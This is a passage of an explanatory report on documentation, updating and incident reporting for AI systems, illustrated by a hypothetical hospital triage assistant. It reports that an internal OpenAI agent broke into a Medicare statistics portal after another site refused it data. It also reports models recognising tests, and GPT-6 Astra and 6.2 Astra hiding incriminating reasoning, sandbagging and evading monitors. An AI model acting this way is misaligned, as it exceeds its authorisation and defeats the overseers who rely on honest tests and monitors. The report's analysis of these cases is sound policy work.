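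In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the requirement. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also knew of no evidence that the attributes had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to drop a bad algorithm. Developers also complained that the rule applied to certified software but not to similar tools sold by many other companies.

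This is weak evidence about use. ONC didn't cite a study showing that nobody read the attributes, which had been available for less than a year. The developers who reported that clinicians lacked time were also paying to provide the information. It should be possible to collect better evidence. In the same proposal, ONC cited developers' own figures for a different feature, including 66 million medications that users of Epic's software had checked against outside records. It gave no comparable count for source attributes.

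Still, probably few clinicians read 31 fields in the middle of a shift. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, an article on health law, notes that the rule left healthcare providers with the burden of evaluating the information. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team might read the attributes once, before a purchase, and reject the tool. Counting how often people opened the attributes at the bedside would miss that benefit. But the commenters' argument also needs evidence, and ONC had found no sign that administrators read the attributes either.

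Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC's final rule removes both the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so the old duties still apply in early December. Once the rule takes effect, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. They will still have to comply with the discrimination rule, which the attributes were supposed to help them do.

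ONC could have kept the full record for purchasing and safety teams and required a short warning for clinicians. That would have addressed the lack of time, though not the complaint about costs, and it is the better approach for the triage assistant.

The public needs some access as well, even if few people ever read a safety record. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers in the first three months without announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Patients and voters have good reason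 to want that figure and shouldn't need a lawsuit to get it, since publishing it would not reveal how any supplier's model works.

### Access to the triage assistant's record

The table is a proposal that goes further than current law requires. It assumes that the auditor and the regulator can see everything listed, but must keep it confidential and cannot take copies of the most sensitive items.

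| Part of the record | What anyone can see | Who gets more | What the limit protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, intended and excluded uses, responsible company | Everything | Nurse: the excluded groups, on screen | No limit needed |
| Main test (12 of 400 urgent cases missed) | Result, interval, method and results by age group; reworded examples | Hospital: the full test report, without details that identify patients | Patients' privacy; the cases' value for future tests |
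| Known fault (chest pain described as indigestion) | A plain description | Nurse: a reminder when a patient mentions indigestion. B and C: invented messages that reproduce the fault | No limit needed |
| D's choices (the 5% limit, the two failed versions) | The choices and D's reasons | Hospital: results for the failed versions | D's unreleased designs |
| System prompt and filter | What the assistant should do and refuse; what the filter blocks | Hospital's safety team: the full text, in confidence | D's trade secrets; security |
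| B's training text | Amount, languages, subjects and types of source | D: the number of its test cases found in the text | B's trade secrets; privacy |
| Unrepaired weakness in A's model | Affected versions, effect and precautions, at once; the string later | C and D: the string, so they can test a filter | Patients, until suppliers have had time to act |
| A's biological-risk test, if it ran one | Score, method and comparison with experts | Specialist evaluators: questions and answers | Public safety; the value of the test |
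| One patient's conversation and rating | Nothing | That patient and the treating staff: everything. D: a version without identifying details | Privacy |
| Serious incidents | Number, type, cause if known, and any action by the regulator | Affected patients: what happened in their own case. A, B and C: details that help them find the fault | Privacy |

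## How is the record kept current after release?

Company D approved version 4 of its safety record on 20 November 2026. Three months later the text could be unchanged, even though the assistant's error rate had risen, nurses had found a new fault and the hospital had started using the assistant for telephone calls. A reader who saw only the November date could not tell whether D had checked the record since.

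### How a record goes out of date

A record can go out of date when the product changes. If C replaces the model file or D adds a tool, some of the old test results no longer apply. The record can also go out of date even if nobody changes the product. The hospital may admit a new group of patients, or someone may publish a better test that shows D's 400 cases were too easy. A different product built on the same model may harm a patient in a way D never considered.

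D's own staff make most of the changes to its product, so D should know about them. Somebody has to go looking for the outside events. The record should therefore name the person who does this and give the date of the last check, even if the check found nothing. It also needs a changelog. D's might look like this, with invented entries:

| Version | Date | What happened | What D changed in the record |
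|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 November 2026 | D launched assistant 2.3 | Error rate: 12 of 400 urgent cases missed |
| 5 | 12 January 2027 | C had replaced the model file the day before | Withdrew the error rate and advised the hospital to stop using the ratings |
| 6 | 26 January 2027 | D repeated its test on the new file | New error rate: 14 of 400 |

For two weeks in January there was no valid error rate, and the hospital knew it. If D had waited for a new figure, the hospital would have relied on the old one during those weeks.

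### When the EU's Code requires an update

The most detailed rules on updating are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers models with systemic risk. Company A's model isn't one of them, but A and D could borrow the rules. Under Measure 7.6, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider updates its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

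- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance, as ones that would defeat its justification, has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, or it has gained tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
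- New developments suggest that the old tests do not predict real behaviour, or better tests now exist.

Only the second example necessarily involves a change to the model or its resources. The fourth also requires a provider to track incidents at other companies, because a "similar model" can be a competitor's.

Before a provider puts a deliberately changed model on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report. In all other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so after learning of the problem. Once the provider has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. "Confirmed" means that the provider's own managers have approved the update, so a provider could take weeks over approval without missing the five-day deadline. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the provider is acting in good faith and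 sends an interim report immediately.

Providers also send an updated report at least every six months for any model among their most capable on the market. They can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The exception for a coming release is the hardest to defend, because customers may go on using the older model for years and a report on its successor won't describe it. The five grounds for an update still apply to the older model, but they depend on the provider noticing that something has happened.

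Every updated report includes a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The updated report goes to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and Measure 7.6 has no provision for sending updates to customers.

### Keeping the old versions

After an accident, an investigator needs to know what the hospital could have read on the day of the accident, so D should never overwrite an old record. The Code's transparency chapter requires signatories to update their model documentation when relevant facts change, keep the previous versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, and protect the documents from unintended alteration. The safety chapter also has a ten-year period, and Article 18 of the AI Act sets the same period for the technical documentation of high-risk systems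 like D's.

The ten years run from the release of the model or system. So if A replaced a document in year nine, the old version could disappear a year later, while hospitals were still using descendants of the model. Keeping a few megabytes of text for longer would cost almost nothing.

The evidence behind the text may disappear much sooner. The hospital only has to keep its automatic logs for six months, and a patient whose illness the assistant underestimated might not learn of the mistake for a year. Under the Code, providers keep their files on serious incidents for at least five years, but that doesn't help if the hospital deleted the conversation before anyone recognised the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain information specifically for investigators, including logs of what an agent did and details of the tools it used.

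### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. This duty will apply to D when the other high-risk rules do, probably in December 2027. If the assistant is a medical device, D must already monitor it under EU medical-device law.

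D's plan might use the nurses' corrections. Suppose the hospital has 100 urgent cases a month and nurses catch every one that the assistant misses. At the original 3% error rate, D would expect three misses a month. If D investigated whenever it saw six or more in a month, it would have a false alarm about once a year. But if the true rate doubled to 6%, D would have only a 56% chance of noticing in any given month. Pooling data from several hospitals would reveal the problem sooner.

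If the number of corrections fell, the assistant might have improved, or the nurses might have started accepting its ratings without much thought. D could check which by having a doctor independently rate a random sample of patients each month.

### Incident reports

A serious incident should lead to a report to the authorities as well as a new version of the record. Three sets of rules cover different companies.

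| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority where it happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
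| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". These include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. They would not include a case in which an AI system missed a patient's heart attack.

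The event would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but Article 73 mostly leaves reporting for medical devices to device law. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform D immediately, and then the authorities.

Under the Code, a provider's first report should give the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the provider's response, but the provider can state what it does not yet know. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. To encourage reporting, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

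None of the three deadlines is for telling customers, so a regulator could know about a dangerous fault within ten days while other hospitals using the same model had not been told.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's incident reporting faced a serious test in 2026. An internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

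| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
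| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. It sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, although Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock.

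About two-thirds of OpenAI's delay came before its security team had documented the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, because such deadlines normally run from when the company becomes aware of a breach. Better monitoring of the agents might have shortened it. The other 29 days are harder to excuse, since OpenAI could have sent a short first notice and added details later.

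#### Who needed to know

Services Australia needed to be told first, by 12 August at the latest, because its portal had a vulnerability that others could exploit. But it was neither OpenAI's customer nor its supplier, so no contract or bill of materials would have led OpenAI to contact it. A developer whose agents can reach the internet needs a separate procedure for warning the owners of systems those agents damage. The procedure should include a phone call to someone on duty and a message to the national cybersecurity agency.

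Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models needed a different warning, that an agent had attacked a second site after the first refused to give it data. They could have responded by restricting which sites their own agents may visit. OpenAI could have told them in August without naming the portal or describing the vulnerability.

After the breach, OpenAI should at least have recorded the task, the tools, the missing safeguards and the sequence of actions in its incident file, and reviewed the safety reports on any similar models it was selling. Measure 7.6 lists incidents involving a similar model as one reason to update a report. The safeguards on the public models might have prevented the breach, but only a test could show that, and the result would belong in the record.

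#### Whether any deadline applied

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI among the Code's signatories. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the five-day reporting period began on 12 August and ended on 17 August. It may not have counted, because the direct effects were small and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover a model that is still in internal testing. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. SB 53 probably didn't apply, because nobody was injured and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

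OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. On 16 September it had already published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended model behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. OpenAI defended itself in a statement to ITPro, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, by saying that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That is true of misalignment in general, but telling the owner of a computer system that you have broken into it is already ordinary practice in security.

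PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's incident procedures, which suited malicious attacks better than a novel case like this one, and recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Such a rule would help the owner of an attacked system, but it should also require notice to companies that use the same model.

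### When an online service changes without notice

In the invented changelog, D learned about C's new model file within a day, but with an online service, D might never learn that the model had changed.

Model developers usually offer two kinds of version name. A general name points to whichever version the developer currently recommends, while a dated name should keep pointing to the same version. In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends dated "snapshots" to customers who want consistent behaviour. Anthropic has promised in its own documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. D should use a dated name and put the retirement date in its record, since 60 days is not long to choose a replacement, repeat the 400-case test and get the hospital's approval.

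*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models responded to the same sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Customers using the general model names would have been moved to the June versions automatically, which made GPT-4 stricter and GPT-3.5 looser on these questions. The figures cover only one set of questions, and refusing more of them is not always safer.

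Developers don't always announce such changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

Even a fixed version can behave differently if something goes wrong on the servers. Anthropic reported in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers during August and early September 2025. The version name did not change during that time. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers.

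Hosts like C add another source of variation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the distribution of answers from each of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with that of the weights Meta had published, and found differences in 11. Tests of Meta's weights may therefore not describe what customers of those services are getting, though a difference does not prove that a service is less safe.

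D could use the same idea without having C's file. On the day of its main test, D would save many answers to a fixed set of messages. It could then send the same messages every week and check whether the new answers differed from the saved ones by more than chance. This check would miss small changes, and might never detect a change that affects only rare cases, so D would still want its contract to require C to announce new files in advance.

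### Where to keep the authoritative copy

If D's website has version 6 and the hospital has a PDF of version 4, everyone needs to know which copy is authoritative. There are four obvious places to keep that copy.

| Place | Who can change it | Who hears about a change | What survives if the supplier goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own site | The supplier, possibly without leaving a trace | Only people the supplier chooses to tell | Perhaps nothing, once nobody pays for the site |
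| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | The account's owner; the site keeps a history, but the owner can erase it | People who have set up alerts | The files, while the site hosts them and nobody deletes them |
| Official register, such as the planned EU database of high-risk systems | The provider updates its entry; the Commission runs the database | The AI Act requires no alerts to users | The entry, though nobody may update it |
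| Append-only public log | Companies can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed | People who monitor the log | Old entries, if others have copies of the log |

An append-only log uses hashes to make tampering visible. The operator's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one "root" hash remains. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can ask for a short proof that today's log still includes all of yesterday's entries. In a log of a million entries, proving that one of them is present takes about 20 hashes. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

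It is better for D to publish the readable record on its site and add only a hash of each version to a public log, because D could never remove a patient's details from the log if it had included them by mistake. D would also send every version to the hospital, which could then prove that its copy was genuine even if D went bankrupt. The official register could give the assistant's status and link to the record. The register's entries on a system's intended purpose and whether it is still on sale are useful, but they don't include an error rate.

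Article 18 also requires each EU country to decide how its authorities will keep access to the technical documentation if a provider goes bankrupt. This helps investigators, but the hospital would still have no one to update the record. The record should therefore have an expiry date. For example, if D has not confirmed it for three months, the hospital should treat the test results as unverified.

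### From Company A to the hospital

Suppose on 1 February 2027 Company A discovers that its base model sometimes overlooks the word "not" in long messages. A patient who writes that her chest pain has *not* gone away could receive a non-urgent rating. A may not issue the kind of advisory that D's software looks for, because the flaw isn't a security vulnerability. The table gives a reasonable timetable and the legal requirements at each step, assuming A's release qualifies for the open-source exemption.

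| Date in 2027 | What should happen | What present rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | A confirms the fault and opens an incident file | Nothing specific; the model is far below the systemic-risk threshold |
| 2 February | A publishes a dated notice and emails everyone who subscribed, including B | Nothing |
| 4 February | B finds the same fault in its medical model and tells C | Nothing |
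| 5 February | C confirms it in the 4-bit version and tells D | Whatever C's contract with D says |
| 8 February | D tests the assistant with long messages, issues version 7 of its record and warns the hospital | Investigation, and a warning if D takes corrective action, under medical-device law if it applies |
| 8 February | The hospital tells nurses to read long messages themselves | Its existing duties to patients |

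Under present rules, Company A could legally keep the notice internal from the first day. If A published it anyway, B would have no duty to read it or pass it on. Without the exemption, A would have to update its documentation and give the relevant parts to companies building on its model, but it would have no clear duty to find the hospital or an unknown customer like D.

From December 2027, Article 20 of the high-risk rules will require D to correct an assistant that breaks the rules and to inform the hospital. The steps from A to B and from B to C will remain voluntary. D can avoid relying on them by subscribing directly to notices from every company in its bill of materials, which is free, provided those companies publish notices.

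Otherwise D may first hear of the fault when a nurse or a patient reports it. Until then the hospital's record stays at version 6, with an error rate of 14 in 400 from a test that contained no long messages.

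## How complete and reliable are the records that exist?

Company D's record for the triage assistant lists a known fault, two failed versions and the weaknesses of its main test. Few real developers publish as much. Most popular models now have some documentation, but it usually describes what a model can do in more detail than how it can fail. Developers write nearly all of this documentation themselves, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests behind it.

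### How much do the largest developers publish?

The best-known survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers have scored AI companies since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December and apparently the latest edition, scores 13 developers on 100 questions each, with one point for each adequate public answer. The questions cover the data and computing power used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

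The final average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of these nine** | **55** | **49** |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
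| xAI | – | 14 |

Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies took part. The five companies that took part in 2024 but not in 2025 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by only six points on average, though IBM and Writer improved a great deal.

Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the questions, adding 55, revising 36 and keeping only 9. They also deliberately made some harder. A company could once earn a point with a vague list of abilities such as "text generation", but now has to name the abilities it specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the results.

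Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. So transparency probably did decline at several large developers, but by much less than the headline suggests.

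A hospital's supplier would care less about the total than about the answers on safety:

| What the developer published | Developers out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Names of outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
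| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap between the first row and the others. Good capability results help sell a model, while publishing a risk could help someone sue the developer.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the other eight averaged 35, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are among the most widely used, averaged only 30.

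The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by publishing bad results. Records that earn a high score may also have gaps. Wan and colleagues scored IBM's Granite 3.3, but the risk results they quote from IBM's report are labeled Granite 3.0. A careful buyer would ask IBM whether it had repeated the tests on the newer version.

### Cards for open-weight models

Companies B and C work with models from public sites, where documentation varies even more. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 85% had a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had a use policy.

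A keyword search of the cards, based on a US government list of AI risks, found words about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183.

Keyword counts are best read as the number of model cards that mention a subject, because they do not measure the quality of the information. A card that says "We have not tested this model for bias" would match just as one with 20 pages of test results would. A card that only links to an excellent safety report might not match. If a company copied another company's card onto a compressed version of the model, the same words would count twice, even though nobody had tested the compressed version.

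The word counts are still useful for comparing cards. A model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words its card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Company D therefore can't assume that a model with millions of users has a thorough record.

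Documentation is worse across Hugging Face as a whole. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that 67% had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

Model cards also get shorter as people modify models. On average, a derivative model's card was about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which probably comes from fine-tuning software. A shorter card isn't always worse, since it doesn't need to repeat everything in the parent's card. But it should include results from tests of the derivative itself, which the software can't report if nobody ran those tests.

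This matters because many people download modified copies instead of originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any publisher, at 16.4%. It repackages and quantises other developers' models, much as C does.

Information about training data has also become scarcer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. None included the information about training data that the definition requires.

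### Why two surveys disagree about xAI

Even a developer that publishes plenty of information may scatter it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, collected 947 different section headings from 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture and test scores, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

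Mamirov and colleagues then built an automatic scoring system that searched the web for documentation on 50 models. Three AI models voted on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Safety topics made up 45% of the score. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

xAI scored about 80% under Mamirov and colleagues' system but 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index. The scores differ partly because the index devotes 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other resources, where xAI published almost nothing. They also apply to different models. The index covered Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1.

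Some of the rest may be due to the scorers. Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent, which found information their own team had missed on about 13 questions per company. But it also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. A vote among three AI models won't correct a mistake that all three make. Company D could use such a system to find documents cheaply, but someone should read them before relying on the score.

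### Licences and use policies

A use policy lists what people may not do with a model. D can learn things from it that test results don't show, such as whether A considers the model unsuitable for medical advice. But Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for almost anything.

A use policy may not be enforceable when combined with such a licence. Under the standard definition, an open source licence cannot exclude particular fields of activity, and the Apache licence grants broad rights without requiring users to accept further terms. If A released its model under that licence and banned medical use in a policy on its website, a court might well decide that the licence overrode the ban. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website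 merely links to. The developer of a downloaded model is also unlikely to notice a breach.

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because the Qwen models' cards and licences did not refer to it. These models made up 19.2% of their sample.

Restrictions can also disappear when someone modifies a model. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive company licences, such as Google's for Gemma, towards permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the original terms. If B had replaced A's restrictive licence with Apache 2.0, D might read only B's card and never learn that A had prohibited the assistant's main use. D needs to check the licence of every model in the lineage.

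### How the leading companies' records compare

The most detailed public records are the system cards for the most capable models, and some are very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives it. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, from Don't Worry About the Vase, roughly estimates more than 200 pages for the next version's card. Free Systems, a site that compares model cards, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which would fill 70 to 80 pages at 350 to 400 words a page.

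These figures don't show which company tests more thoroughly, since Anthropic's pages include charts and OpenAI publishes its card as a website. The contents differ as well. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five models from 2025:

| Model | Subjects with the most attention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Attacks by outside testers, biological risks, cybersecurity, deception |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from agents, cheating on tasks, studies of the model's internal workings, the model's own welfare |
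| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, environmental impact, severe risks |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous knowledge |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental impact, quantisation, safeguards, fine-tuning |

A company choosing between them would struggle to find one safety test that all five developers had run in the same way.

Some developers also publish model cards late or not at all, which leaves the first customers without them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its model card on 16 April. xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That reasoning would make little sense to a hospital, because a less advanced model can still give fatal advice.

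Some recent cards came out promptly. Anthropic dated its Fable 5 card 9 June 2026, the day of the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to the model.

A card published promptly may still contain mistakes. Two days after the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic published corrections because it had given the wrong setting for the model's best result on one test and labelled several charts about Fable as Mythos. The changelog for GPT-6 Astra lists an error that is more serious for a medical buyer. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. The model had been out since early September, so a company choosing a model for a hospital could have compared the wrong numbers for more than two weeks. Both companies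 deserve credit for listing their corrections, which let readers see what had changed.

### Are the statements true?

OpenAI found and corrected its own HealthBench mistake. Other mistakes may go uncorrected, because the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them, scores the answers and decides what to publish.

Publishing only selected results can mislead people even if every number is accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

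Test questions can also leak into the training data, and none of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much the two overlapped.

A newer problem is that models can recognise some tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, the results will understate the risk in ordinary use. In the simplest case, the model always behaves safely in tests it recognises:

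measured unsafe rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × unsafe rate in ordinary use

Suppose an old and a new version of a model both behave unsafely 10% of the time in ordinary use, but never when they recognise a test. The old version recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate is 8%. The new version recognises 60%, so its measured rate is 4%. The developer could honestly report that it had halved the measured rate, although customers would be no safer.

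OpenAI's recent cards give some reason for concern. One way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra better at hiding. In a passage that a forum user copied, OpenAI wrote that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. These tests don't show that it does so for ordinary customers.

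The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but similar scores are weaker evidence of similar safety if the newer model recognises more of the tests.

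Self-reporting still has some value. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so unfavourable statements are usually more credible than favourable ones. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The new estimate is still the company's own judgement, but readers can see that evidence changed it.

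### Who could check them?

The easiest check is to have someone else repeat the test. A developer can publish the questions, prompts, settings and scoring code, and a customer can run them on the same model. For the triage assistant, D could let the hospital run the 400 urgent cases itself. Repeating the test would expose a mistake like OpenAI's wrong configuration, unless the customer copied the same setting. It wouldn't show whether D had chosen cases that were too easy. Once D published the cases, another developer could also train on them, so D could publish some and keep the rest for an outside evaluator.

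An outside evaluator can also design new tests and inspect things the developer won't publish. But "independently tested" can mean anything from a week with a chatbot to months of access to the model's internals. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of information an evaluation report should give: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The hospital would need most of these to know how far to trust an auditor's approval.

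An auditor should always check the statements that could hurt patients if false, and check a random sample of the rest. Suppose a record contains 200 factual statements, 20 of them false. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false statement. But if the only false statement is the rate of missed emergencies, the chance of checking it is 10%.

California has adopted part of this approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the governor convened, recommended a "trust but verify" policy in which developers would publish information about their models, and outside evaluations and whistleblower protections would help people check it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by stating that nobody outside the company tested the model.

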